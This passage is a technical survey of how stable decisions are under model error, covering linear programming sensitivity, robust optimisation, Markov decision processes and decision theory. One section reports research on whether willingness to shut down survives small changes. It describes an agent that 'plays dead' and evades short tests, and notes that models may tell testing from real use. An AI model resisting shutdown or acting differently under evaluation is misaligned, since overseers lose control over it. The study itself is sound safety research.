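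In *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming*, Jansen, de Jong and colleagues (1997) described such problems with standard software and tried three approaches on a large model of an oil refinery. The first uses bases. The second uses the optimal partition, which separates the variables that are positive in some optimal plan from those that are zero in all of them. The third tracks the optimal value, and on the farm it would show that profit falls by 2.5 with one hectare fewer but does not rise with one more. The last two do not depend on where the solver stops. In *The difference between the managerial and mathematical interpretation of sensitivity analysis results*, Koltai and Terlaky (2000) found that most commercial packages still reported whether a basis stays optimal, not whether the values of the decision variables do.

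For a stability check on the objective, this error is at least on the cautious side. A plan stays optimal as long as its basis does, so the printed range can be too narrow but not too wide. An agent relying on the first printout would abstain when wheat earned 5, although the plan stays optimal up to 8.

### How narrow the ranges are

Degeneracy is common. Derval, Miftari and colleagues (2025) found it in 85 per cent of the optimal bases they examined in *Efficient LP warmstart for linear modifications of the constraint matrix*, a study of how far the constraint coefficients can change before a basis stops being optimal.

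One method replaces the constraint matrix A with A + λD, where D fixes the direction of the change and λ its size. Varying only λ avoids the computationally hard problem of checking every combination of errors. Finding the exact interval of λ took a median of 119 milliseconds, and the largest problem had 349,120 constraints. For most problems, λ ranged from −1 to 1, with the planner's original model at the midpoint, λ = 0.

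The median stability interval was 0.0086 wide, on ranges of width 2. Where λ = 1 represents a change of 30 to 50 per cent in a coefficient, an interval of that width centred on the original model covers errors of only about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. When Derval and colleagues divided each range into 101 evenly spaced values, the original basis was optimal at a median of one value, the one representing the original model. They found a median of 52 different optimal bases across the whole grid.

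The results depended heavily on the kind of problem. The last column of the table gives the share of directions, counting up and down separately, in which the basis lasted less than a millionth of a unit of λ.

| Problems | Number | What changes with λ | Median grid values with the original basis optimal | Directions with almost no range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netlib | 115 | up to three coefficients in each of 100 random constraints, by 30 to 50% at the ends | 1 | 56% |
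| MIPLIB | 31 | the same | 1 | 55% |
| Facility location | 72 | all capacities together, from 70 to 100% of their full size | 26 | 1% |
| Scheduling of power stations | 54 | coefficients of power output, by random amounts up to 30% | 1 | 15% |
| Models of real systems | 126 | one meaningful change, such as a fuel price | 1 | 8% |

These problems are not a random sample of the decisions that planners face. Netlib and MIPLIB are collections for testing solvers, and changing 100 constraints at once gives a basis many chances to stop being optimal. All the models outside Netlib originally required some variables to be whole numbers, but Derval and colleagues dropped that requirement. The figure of 0.0086 is also meaningful only relative to the size of the changes in D. But in the models of real systems, where the changes were chosen to make physical sense, the basis also usually stopped being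 optimal before the next grid value. Across the whole study, the basis stayed optimal to the end of the range in only 80 of the 796 directions, so at most 40 of the 398 bases can have stayed optimal throughout.

A check that required an unchanged basis would therefore stop an agent most of the time in problems like these. Many of those stops could be pointless, since the old plan may still be nearly optimal after the basis changes, as with the farmer's barley. The study counts changes of basis but does not measure the regret of keeping the old plan.

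### Optimal on paper, impossible in the field

As the farmer's seed order showed, a plan can become impossible while its basis stays optimal, and a small error is enough to cause this. If a hectare of potatoes needs 3.1 weeks of labour instead of 3, the old plan needs 6.1 weeks, but the farmer has only 6. Optimal plans are especially vulnerable because they lie at corners, where some limits have no slack.

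Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested how serious the problem is on 90 Netlib programs. According to their later survey, *Robust optimization* (2002), they treated every coefficient in an equality constraint as exact, along with every simple fraction such as 1 or 0.25. They treated coefficients like 8.598819 as uncertain, because such numbers usually come from measurements or forecasts. They changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01 per cent and checked whether the original optimal solution still satisfied the constraints.

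In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution violated some constraint by more than 50 per cent of its limit. The violation exceeded 100 per cent in 6 of the 13, and reached 210,000 per cent in a problem called PILOT4 (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, *Robust Optimization*, 2009).

One constraint of PILOT4 shows how this can happen. It requires a sum of terms to be at least 23.4. At the optimal solution, one term contributes about 104,958 and the others subtract about 104,935, leaving exactly the required amount. If the coefficients of the negative terms are all 0.1 per cent too small in absolute value, the correct sum is lower by 105, or about −82, a shortfall of 450 per cent of the limit. Even when the errors were random and independent, and no larger than 0.1 per cent, the solution broke this constraint half the time, and the average violation was 125 per cent.

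Robust optimisation builds uncertainty about the data into the problem. The planner chooses an uncertainty set, which plays the same role as the perturbation set M, and accepts only plans that satisfy every constraint for all the data in the set. It then picks the plan with the best guaranteed value.

Suppose the labour needed per hectare may be up to 10 per cent higher or lower than estimated for either crop. A robust plan has to fit within 6 weeks of labour even if wheat needs 1.1 weeks per hectare and potatoes need 3.3. The best such plan is about 3.27 hectares of wheat and 0.73 of potatoes. It earns about $12,730 instead of $13,000, a loss of about 2 per cent. The original plan could need 6.6 weeks of labour.

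With interval data, the robust problem of finding the best plan that never breaks a constraint is a linear program of manageable size. Solving it is therefore easier than checking whether one basis is optimal in every scenario.

Guarding against every error being at its worst at once can be too cautious when errors are random and independent. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore also use an ellipsoidal uncertainty set, which leaves out the corners of the box, where all the errors are extreme together. In effect, this gives each constraint a safety margin of Ω standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Ω = 5.24 keeps the chance of breaking a given constraint below one in a million. Using the ellipsoidal set is safe only if the planner has good reason to believe that the errors are random and that extreme ones are very rare.

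Robustness worsens the objective more in some problems than in others. For each of the Netlib problems, protection against errors of 0.1 per cent worsened the objective by less than 1 per cent. It worsened the objective much more for a 40-ring antenna, which had to keep the signal close to full strength, between 0.9 and 1, in the desired directions and let as little as possible leak out elsewhere.

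| Antenna design | Largest leak, no errors | Largest leak, 0.1% errors | Largest leak, 2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoidal set | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Robust, interval set | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

When the strength of each ring is set exactly, the robust designs leak about four to six times as much as the ordinary optimal design. But errors of one part in a thousand in those strengths make the ordinary design useless and barely affect the robust ones.

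Ben-Tal and colleagues state the assumptions behind the basic method. The constraints must be ones that the planner cannot tolerate breaking. The guarantee holds only within the uncertainty set, so, like a stability check, it depends on the set covering the true data. The planner must also fix every amount before learning those data. A farmer who can plant one hectare, see how long it takes and then decide about the rest has better options than the robust plan.

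## How does stability change when an agent acts over many steps?

An agent that acts over time can correct early mistakes, like the farmer who plants one hectare first. But when it plans many steps ahead, it relies on its world model at every step, so a small error in the model can add up to a large error in the comparison between two actions.

### Decisions over time

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent acting over many steps. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor g between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by g to the power t, so a reward ten steps away counts for 35 per cent of its size when g = 0.9 and 90 per cent when g = 0.99. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − g), which is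 10 for g = 0.9 and 100 for g = 0.99.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Let V(s) be the expected discounted total from state s under the best policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a now and follows the best policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + g Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Here r is the reward, P gives the probability of each next state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The best action in s has the highest action value, and V(s) equals that value. Q(s, a) replaces the U(a, m) used for a single decision.

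Suppose an agent controls a machine. Each day it can run the machine at full speed, which earns 1, or at reduced speed, which earns 0.95. At full speed the machine breaks down with probability p each day, and a broken machine never earns anything again. At reduced speed it never breaks. Always running at full speed is worth 1/(1 − g(1 − p)), and always running at reduced speed is worth 0.95/(1 − g). Full speed is therefore best as long as

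p ≤ (1 − g)/(19g).

For g = 0.9, full speed stays the best choice as long as the machine breaks down no more than once in 171 days. The limit is once in 1,881 days for g = 0.99 and once in 18,981 days for g = 0.999. The machine is the same in all three cases, but the stability region shrinks about tenfold each time the horizon grows tenfold.

### How large a gap is enough?

The action gap in a state is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. If p = 0 in the agent's model, running at reduced speed for one day lowers that day's reward by 0.05 and changes nothing afterwards. The gap is therefore 0.05 for any discount factor.

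If every action value in the model is wrong by at most e, the action that looks best is truly the best whenever its gap over the next-best action is larger than 2e. Its true value is at most e lower than the model's figure, and the true value of any other action is at most e higher, so the difference between them shrinks by at most 2e. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, states this as a theorem for all states at once. The argument holds whether the gap is measured in the model or in the true values, so an agent that knows e can apply it using only its own model.

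To find e, suppose that the model has the right rewards but the wrong transition probabilities. Let d be the largest L1 error for any state and action, where the L1 error is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The model then puts at most d/2 of the probability on the wrong next states. Since values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − g), this changes the expected value of the next state by at most d/(2(1 − g)). The values of the next states are themselves wrong by at most e. Both errors apply one step later, so discounting multiplies them by g:

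e ≤ g·d/(2(1 − g)) + g·e.

Solving for e gives

e ≤ g·d/(2(1 − g)²).

The bound has two factors of 1/(1 − g), one because a wrong transition can affect all later rewards and the other because the error can recur at every step. Researchers call this bound the simulation lemma. Its usual form compares the value of one fixed policy in two models, and the lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) use the same kind of recursion for the best policies.

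If d = 0.001, the model misplaces one part in 2,000 of the probability. For g = 0.9, the bound gives e = 0.045, so the best action needs a gap of 0.09 on a scale of 10, or 0.9 per cent of the scale. For g = 0.99, the bound gives e = 4.95, and the required gap rises to 9.9 on a scale of 100, or 9.9 per cent.

Part of this rise comes from the way the bound treats repeated errors. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion lets the model misplace a fresh d/2 of the probability at every step, which soon amounts to more than all of it. They instead track how much the two predictions still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − d/2 of the overlap survives each step, which leads to

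e ≤ 1/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − d/2)).

No bound that uses only g and d can be smaller. Lobel and Parr prove this with two models that match the machine at full speed. The machine never breaks in one model and breaks with probability d/2 per step in the other.

| Discount factor | Largest possible total | Required gap, usual bound | Required gap, tight bound | Gap for the machine | Full speed stays best up to |
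|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1 breakdown in 171 days |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 0.05 | 1 in 1,881 days |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 666 | 0.05 | 1 in 18,981 days |

The tight bound helps most when g is close to 1, but it stops helping when g gets too close. With d = 0.001, once the largest possible total exceeds about 2,000, the required gap is larger than any gap can be.

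### Why long horizons make certified stability scarce

The required gap grows roughly with the square of the horizon, while most actual gaps barely grow. If the agent can take the second-best action and return to the original state within k steps, it loses at most k steps' worth of rewards, so the gap is at most k, however long the horizon. With g = 0.99 and d = 0.001, the test cannot certify any choice if the agent could take an alternative and return within nine steps. Waiting for one step is often such an alternative, and it limits the gap to 1.

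The test can therefore succeed only where every alternative causes a large and lasting loss, so it fails in the many everyday situations where a wrong step does little harm. The loss in those situations is also bounded, since Lobel and Parr show that an agent planning with the wrong model loses at most 2e compared with the best policy. With g = 0.9, the regret is at most 0.09 out of a possible 10.

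A failed test also doesn't mean that the choice would change. For g = 0.9, the machine's gap of 0.05 is below the required 0.09, but a breakdown probability of 0.0005, the most that d = 0.001 allows, is far below the limit of one in 171. The error lowers both action values by almost the same amount, because the agent would go back to full speed the next day in either case, whereas the test assumes that the error lowers one value and raises the other.

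An exact formula, which Jamieson gives in a university lecture, shows which errors matter. If P and P̂ are the true and the modelled transition probabilities under a fixed policy, the error in its action values is

Q − Q̂ = g(I − gP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V.

The term (P − P̂)V is how much errors in the transition probabilities change the expected value of the next state, and multiplying by the inverse matrix adds up these changes over all later steps. An error that moves probability between two equally valuable states adds nothing to this term, but it counts fully toward the L1 error.

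The L1 error also treats a near miss like a complete miss. If a shop's model predicts exactly 100 customers a day and 101 come, the L1 error is 2, the largest possible. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one, is only 1 customer. *Model approximation* uses this distance to bound the loss of a shop that orders stock with a wrong estimate of demand. The bound is small if the estimate is close, but it still grows with 1/(1 − g)².

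A model with a small L1 error can also omit an important event. Kern, Simroth and Zähle (2019), in *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*, describe transport planners who leave unlikely events out of their models for lack of data, although such events may greatly change the expected cost. They calculate how fast the optimal value changes as the probability of an omitted event rises from zero. For the machine, this rate is −g/(1 − g)², or −90 for g = 0.9 and −9,900 for g = 0.99. With the longer horizon (g = 0.99), a breakdown chance of one in 10,000 per day lowers the optimal value by almost 1 point out of 100. An analyst can use the rate to help decide which missing events to collect more data on. But the rate doesn't show whether the best action changes, because the values of all the actions may fall together.

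### Where the choice changes

According to Pokou's theorem, the best action can change only in states where the gap is at most 2e. Pokou also proves that if the action values vary continuously from state to state, the gap is zero on the boundary between the regions where different actions are best. Changes therefore happen near these boundaries, as they do on the farm's map.

Small changes to a model can change the best action even when that action is unique. *Optimal Navigation in Stochastic and Disordered Gridworlds* (2026) studies an agent that steers towards a target on a grid, and calculates how often random irregularities in the environment change the best move. When the steering force is strong, changes are most common on the horizontal and vertical lines through the target, even though the best move there is unique without the irregularities. When the force is weak, the best move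 seldom changes close to the target, because it mostly still points towards the target. The best moves also no longer depend on the force's exact strength when it is weak, so an error in that parameter alone would not change them.

During a long task, the agent passes through many states, several of which may be near boundaries. If each state has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing the check, only 36 per cent of 20-step tasks have a stable action at every step, and fewer than 1 per cent of 100-step tasks do. Checking only the next action is less demanding. However, an action that is best in every model can still be a mistake if the agent could first find out which model is right.

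Early deep reinforcement learning provides an example of unstable choices. A neural network learns to estimate action values from experience, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often that action changed while agents learned to play Atari games. In a typical run, a single network update, based on a tiny sample of experience, changed the preferred action in about 10 per cent of states. Schaul and colleagues had informally asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000.

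Late in training, after performance had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5 per cent of states. This happened even in Pong, where the agent was arguably playing optimally. Most of these changes were between actions with different effects. Small action gaps seem to be part of the explanation, because the preferred action changed much less often when Schaul and colleagues used a learning method that widens the gaps. The changes also became far rarer when a linear function replaced the deep network.

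These results come from agents in training, and the perturbations are updates to estimated values rather than deliberate changes to a world model. They still show that an agent's choices can be very unstable while its performance stays steady. A check that required the same action after every update would have stopped these agents constantly, mostly for changes that had no visible effect on their scores.

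### Does willingness to shut down survive a small change?

Gaps and bounds concern the agent's choice, but a safety engineer may care more about one outcome, such as whether the agent lets people switch it off. An agent that seeks power for almost any purpose has a reason to avoid shutdown. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can never leave, and ask whether an agent that reaches them in one process will also reach them in a similar one.

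A bisimulation metric measures the distance between two processes. Two states are close if every action earns nearly the same reward in both and leads to states that are also close. This definition is recursive, so the distance between two states depends on everything that can happen after them. The distance between two processes is the largest distance from any state in either process to its closest counterpart in the other.

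Their theorem covers all near-optimal policies. Suppose that every policy within 1 point of the optimum in the original process shuts down within 20 steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar process, every policy within half a point of the optimum shuts down within 21 steps on average. The theorem guarantees that this outcome is stable, but the agent may choose different actions on the way to it.

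The theorem also requires that no other state in the altered process be too close to shutdown. Gunter and colleagues show what can happen without this condition by adding a state in which the agent is "playing dead". The state earns almost nothing, like shutdown, and the agent usually stays there for a long time, but one action available there gives it a tiny chance at each step of returning to work. Every transition that used to end in shutdown now leads to this state instead. The change can be arbitrarily small under the bisimulation metric, yet the near-optimal policies go from always shutting down to never doing so.

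A test could easily miss the difference. If the chance of waking is one in 10,000 per step, an agent that tries to wake stays inactive for 10,000 steps on average, and a test that watches it for 1,000 steps has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it move. Gunter and colleagues compare this to digital organisms that played dead in evolution experiments. Their construction is rather artificial because it removes every route to real shutdown, which makes it closer to a faulty off switch than to an agent that has learned to avoid a working one. But it still proves that similarity between two processes isn't enough for safety if something that merely resembles the safe outcome can replace it.

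Gunter and colleagues also consider a fixed policy, such as that of a trained language model whose inputs change slightly between testing and use. They prove that a small enough change cannot make the probability of eventual shutdown drop suddenly, and they give an upper bound on the drop. With a single shutdown state, the bound is L(1 + L) times the size of the change, where L is roughly the number of steps the agent takes to shut down. The multiplier is 110 for L = 10 and 10,100 for L = 100, so at L = 100 a change of size 0.00001 could lower the probability of shutdown by about 10 percentage points. The size of a change is a sum over all states and actions, so in a large process tiny differences can add up to more than this.

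As with the action gap, the guarantee weakens roughly with the square of the time involved. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful. They add that a more capable model may distinguish testing from real use more sharply, which would make the relevant change larger.

Their definition of safety is also weak. If any agent has a one in 1,000 chance of shutting down at each step, it will shut down within 1,000 steps on average, however much harm it does first. An agent can also resist shutdown for a while and still satisfy the definition.

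### What can an observer rule out?

The bounds so far assume that somebody knows roughly how wrong the model is, but an outside observer may know the agent only from its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what such an observer can predict when conditions change. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility and that its world model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where people have observed the agent. Many world models may satisfy these conditions.

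The observer can rule out an action if some alternative is better in every model consistent with the observations. If only one action remains, the observer can predict it with certainty. The decision is then stable over a perturbation set that contains all these models.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned how well each works, but doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original data, 40 per cent of patients had that level. Treatment A helped all of these patients and treatment B helped half, so A looks like the obvious choice.

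Two world models fit the original data perfectly but predict different results when the drug fixes everyone's blood pressure. In one, A helps 80 per cent of patients and B helps 20 per cent. In the other, A helps 40 per cent and B helps 80 per cent. We can't tell from the data which model is right, because 60 per cent of the patients never had the relevant blood pressure, and they may differ from the others in ways nobody recorded.

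Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for ruling out an action. When utility is either 0 or 1 and the observer knows nothing else about the patient, it says that B can be ruled out in favour of A if

P(A helps, and the patient has that level) + P(B fails, and the patient has that level) > 1.

Each probability comes from patients who received the relevant treatment. The condition allows for the worst case among everyone else, in which A would fail and B would help. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer cannot rule out B. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out B if more than two thirds of the patients already had that blood pressure. Predictions are therefore most secure when the new conditions were already common in the old setting.

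Observing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, no amount of data from the original setting can rule out any action. The worst-case advantage of A over B also depends on the assumptions about the agent. In the example, it is −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. It falls to about −0.55 if the agent's model may differ from the data by 0.1, measured as misplaced probability. If the agent has no known connection to the intended objective and may be pursuing another, the advantage falls to −1, and the agent's behaviour gives no information about what it will do next.

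An agent that learns from the same records has a similar problem. Both models fit its data equally well, so its perturbation set should include both, and neither treatment is stable. The agent could pass the check only by leaving out a model that it has no evidence against.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any goal-directed agent that behaves flexibly enough must have a world model, and gives an algorithm that recovers the model with bounded error. The agent's behaviour must be highly consistent with its model, but it need not be optimal. The 2e argument still applies, so an observer can be sure which action the agent prefers only where the gap between actions is large enough relative to the remaining error.

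## Should the action stay the same, or only its results stay acceptable?

People affected by an action may care more about whether its results stay acceptable when the model changes than about whether it is still the best choice.

### A near-tie and a rare disaster

A driver can take a coast road or a hill road. In one world model the coast road scores 10.0 and the hill road 9.9, and in another the scores are swapped. The best road depends on the model, so the decision is unstable, and an agent that acts only on stable decisions would abstain. But its regret would be at most 0.1 on either road.

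Another driver has to reach the far side of a frozen lake. Driving across the ice scores 10 in 99 models and −1000 in one, where the ice breaks. The road around the lake scores 9 in all 100. Crossing is the best action in 99 per cent of the models, but if they are all equally likely, its average score is

(99 × 10 − 1000)/100 = −0.1.

A strict stability check would stop the agent at the lake too, because crossing isn't best in every model. But it treats both drivers the same, although one risks a regret of 0.1 and the other 1,009. A looser check can be worse. If it requires agreement in only 95 per cent of the models, the agent drives onto the ice. If it draws 20 of the 100 models at random and requires the same action in all 20, it has an 80 per cent chance of missing the model in which the ice breaks.

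The fraction of models that favour an action does not measure how good the action is. It gives a win by 1 point the same weight as a loss by 1,009. Crossing has the higher average only if the chance of the ice breaking is below 1 in 1,010. The fraction also depends on how the analyst lists the possibilities. Adding 900 more models in which the ice holds would raise it to 99.9 per cent, but the ice would be no safer.

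### How far is the choice from changing?

Decision theorists began by measuring how much the inputs to a decision must change before the choice changes. In *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs (1968) considered a decision maker who is not satisfied with any particular probabilities for the possible states of the world. They outlined six ways to proceed and examined one in detail, finding the smallest change in the probabilities that would make a different action best, and gave an algorithm for computing it.

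Suppose the driver at the coast gives the model in which the coast road is better a probability of 50.1 per cent. Lowering that probability by 0.1 percentage points makes the two roads equally good. Suppose the driver at the lake thinks the ice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking. Crossing then scores 9.9 on average, and raising the chance of breaking by 0.09 percentage points makes the road around the lake equally good. By this measure, the two choices are about equally fragile.

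If each estimate is wrong by one percentage point in the unfavourable direction, the driver at the coast loses 0.002 points on average by keeping the original choice, and the driver at the lake loses 9.2.

### What does a slightly wrong model cost?

*Stable Decision Problems* (Kadane and Chuang, 1978) defines stability by this kind of loss. People can state their probabilities and losses only approximately, and someone who acts on the approximate versions will do somewhat worse, judged by the true versions, than someone who acts on the true ones. Roughly, a decision problem is strongly stable if this excess loss shrinks to zero as the approximations approach the truth, even if the action changes along the way.

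Squared error, a very common measure of loss, fails this test. Suppose an agent has to guess a number. Its best guess is the number's average under its beliefs, say 0. Suppose the correct beliefs are the same except for a 1 in 1,000 chance that the number is 1,000. The correct average is then 1, so guessing 0 gives an expected loss 1 higher than guessing 1. If the agent instead overlooks a 1 in a million chance that the number is a million, the excess loss is still 1. Kadane and Chuang show that the agent's beliefs can come as close to the correct ones as we like without reducing the excess loss.

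*Robust Bayesian Choice* (Stanca, 2023) gives a more extreme version, in which the overlooked number grows with the square of the odds against it. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the number is a million moves the best guess from 0 to 1,000, and the excess loss from still guessing 0 is a million.

Kadane and Chuang prove that this cannot happen if the loss is bounded and varies continuously with the state of the world, at a rate that does not depend on the action. Such a problem is strongly stable whatever the agent believes. For example, if the unknown number must lie between −100 and 100, overlooking a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is 100 raises the expected loss by only 0.01, and overlooking a 1 in a million chance raises it by almost nothing.

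It matters whether the loss is continuous as well as whether it is bounded. Suppose the ice on the lake holds any truck of up to 10 tonnes, and the agent is certain that its truck weighs exactly 10. If the truck weighs a gram more, the ice breaks. The loss is bounded, but it does not shrink as the error in the weight shrinks. In Kadane and Chuang's analysis of such thresholds, the problem becomes stable if the agent spreads its probability smoothly over the possible weights instead of putting a lump of it exactly on the limit.

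The theorem concerns what happens in the limit, so we can't use it to work out how good an approximation has to be. The choice between the lake and the road, with its 100 models, is strongly stable in Kadane and Chuang's sense when 1 in 10,000 is the right chance of the ice breaking. But the bound on the loss is so large that the approximation has to be very close. For crossing to be at most 0.1 points worse than the road, the true chance must be below about 1 in 920.

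Stanca connects this approach with stability of choice. Stanca calls a decision maker robust if the value of the best available action changes continuously with beliefs. A decision maker is strongly robust if, in addition, the nearly best actions converge to an action that was originally best as the altered beliefs approach the original ones. The near-tie on the coast shows the difference. If both models have a probability of exactly one half, each road scores 9.95. A tiny change in the probabilities hardly affects the best score, but it can switch the best road. Stanca proves that robustness always holds when the set of available actions is compact, which rules out cases like the guess that goes to infinity. With a compact set and a single best action, strong robustness holds too.

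It is hard for an observer to change somebody's beliefs slightly to see what they would choose, so Stanca alters the actions instead. In one example, an investor divides money between a safe asset that pays ⅓ and a risky asset whose payment is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. With logarithmic utility, the investor puts 71.63 per cent into the risky asset. Suppose the investor came to believe there was a small chance that the risky asset pays exactly 1. An analyst can reproduce the effect by changing the asset so that it pays 1 in a small set of states, chosen so that each division of the money has the same expected utility as it would under the altered beliefs.

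Stanca's main theorem is that a decision maker is robust if and only if, as the alterations shrink, nearly best choices in such altered problems come arbitrarily close to a best choice in the original one. This condition is weaker than the one a stability check requires, because it allows a switch between actions that are almost equally good and covers only changes that shrink to nothing, whereas the perturbation set M has a fixed size.

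### Looking for the models that hurt most

Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, show how to compute a number for a particular decision, which neither theorem gives. They consider all probability distributions within a chosen distance of an approximate model's distribution and find the highest expected loss an action could have under any of them. They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

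The worst distribution is found by multiplying the probability of each state by exp(λL), where L is the action's loss in that state, and then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. This shifts probability from states with a low loss to states with a high loss. The number λ is zero when the distance is zero and grows as the distance grows.

In the lake example, the loss is minus the score, and the ice initially has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking. With λ = 0.001, the chance rises to about 2.7 in 10,000 and crossing still scores 9.7 on average. With λ = 0.005, the chance rises to 1.5 per cent and the average score falls to −5.5. Watson and Holmes prove that the worst expected loss initially rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the loss. The variance is about 102 for crossing the lake but only 0.0025 for taking the coast road. These variances differ by a factor of about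 40,000, although the distance to a change of choice was almost the same for the two drivers.

Watson and Holmes also analyse a fictitious decision on whether to fund a vaccine, using a model with 28 uncertain parameters. Continuing without the vaccine has a slightly lower expected loss, but its losses vary more and its bad outcomes are worse. An analyst who compared only the expected losses would see little difference between the options and miss the greater risk of continuing without the vaccine.

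The method has two limitations. It only multiplies the approximate model's probabilities, and zero stays zero, so if that model gives the ice no chance of breaking, so does every distribution the method considers. The analyst also has to choose the distance. Watson and Holmes suggest going no further than the point where the worst 1 per cent of simulated outcomes has 99 per cent of the probability, but they regard the choice as an open problem.

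### Worst value, largest regret and tolerable error

An agent may have a set of models but no probabilities for them. Abraham Wald proposed choosing the action whose worst result is best. This rule is called maximin when applied to values and minimax when applied to losses. Here, an action's worst-case value is its lowest score across the models in M. Minimax regret, which goes back to Savage in 1951, instead selects the action whose largest regret across the models is smallest. The table compares these measures with the fraction of models and the average.

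| | Coast road | Hill road | Across the lake | Around the lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in which it is best | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 99 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Average, all models equally likely | 9.95 | 9.95 | −0.1 | 9 |
| Worst-case value | 9.9 | 9.9 | −1000 | 9 |
| Largest regret | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,009 | 1 |
| Models in which it scores at least 9 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Models in which it scores at least 9.5 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 99 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

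Worst-case value and minimax regret both favour going around the lake, and both treat the two roads at the coast as equally good. But they can rank options differently. Suppose a new seed scores 0 in one model and 100 in another, while the old seed scores 1 in both. Worst-case value favours the old seed, because its lowest score is 1 rather than 0, while minimax regret favours the new seed, because its largest regret is 1 rather than 99.

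Watson and Holmes criticise Wald's rule as extremely pessimistic because it ignores any evidence about which outcomes are likely. Under this rule, the driver would go around the lake even if the ice had a one in a billion chance of breaking. A weakness of minimax regret is that the choice between two actions can depend on a third that the agent does not take. If the farmer could also grow a speculative crop that scores 200 in the first model and −1000 in the second, the largest regrets would become 200 for the new seed, 199 for the old seed and 1,100 for the speculative crop. The farmer would then switch from the new seed to the old one. An agent that keeps thinking of new options could change its mind in this way without learning anything about the world.

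Both rules also need a definite set of models. Info-gap decision theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is meant for cases where nobody can say how wrong the best estimate might be. Its starting point is a requirement that the result has to meet. The robustness of an action is the largest error in the estimate at which the action is still certain to meet the requirement:

robustness(a) = the largest α such that U(a, m) ≥ r for every model m within distance α of the estimate.

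Here r is the required result. The theory favours the action with the greatest robustness.

A delivery company, for example, can use vans or drones. If the wind is as forecast, the vans deliver 80 parcels a day and the drones 100. Each unit of wind above the forecast reduces deliveries by 10 parcels for the vans and 30 for the drones. If the wind might exceed the forecast by up to 2 units, the vans are sure to deliver at least 60 parcels and the drones only 40, so worst-case value favours the vans. But if a contract requires 75 parcels a day, the vans can meet it with up to 0.5 units of extra wind and the drones with up to 0.83, so info-gap robustness favours the drones. Ben-Haim (2010) uses cases like this, where the two options' performance curves cross, to show that the two rules differ. When neither option can guarantee the requirement, Ben-Haim prefers the one that meets it over a wider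 range of conditions.

In this example, the drones succeed in every wind in which the vans succeed, so they are also at least as likely to meet the contract, whatever the probabilities of different winds. Ben-Haim states conditions under which greater robustness always means a higher probability of success, but they do not hold for every problem.

The choice depends heavily on the required score. Suppose the lake models are ordered by how much thinner the ice is than estimated, and the ice breaks only in the last one. If the driver needs a score of at least 9, going around never fails and is the more robust action. If the driver needs 9.5, going around fails even when the estimate is right, so crossing becomes more robust. A score of −1000 then counts as no worse a failure than 9.4. Info-gap robustness can therefore recommend a disastrous gamble if the requirement reflects what the agent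 hopes for instead of the lowest score it can safely accept.

### A radius around a guess

Info-gap robustness is a stability radius, the distance from an estimate to the nearest point at which some property fails. In *A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* (2021), the radius is how far an uncertain parameter can move while a fixed solution stays optimal or almost optimal. In *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026), the property is the conclusion of a statistical analysis. That paper treats the permitted changes and the measure of their size as part of the scientific specification, to be declared openly.

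The farmer's plan of 3 hectares of wheat and 1 of potatoes has both kinds of radius. It stays optimal if the two profits are wrong by up to 14 per cent. The plan should earn $13,000. It is certain to earn at least $10,000 if the profits are wrong by up to 23 per cent, but it is certain to earn at least $12,000 only if they are wrong by less than 8 per cent. The results can therefore stay acceptable after the best choice has changed, or become unacceptable while it stays the same.

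The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has long argued that such a radius is the wrong tool when the estimate is poor. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), he points out that it measures robustness only near the estimate. Under severe uncertainty, the range of possibilities is vast, and nothing indicates that the truth is more likely to be near the estimate than anywhere else.

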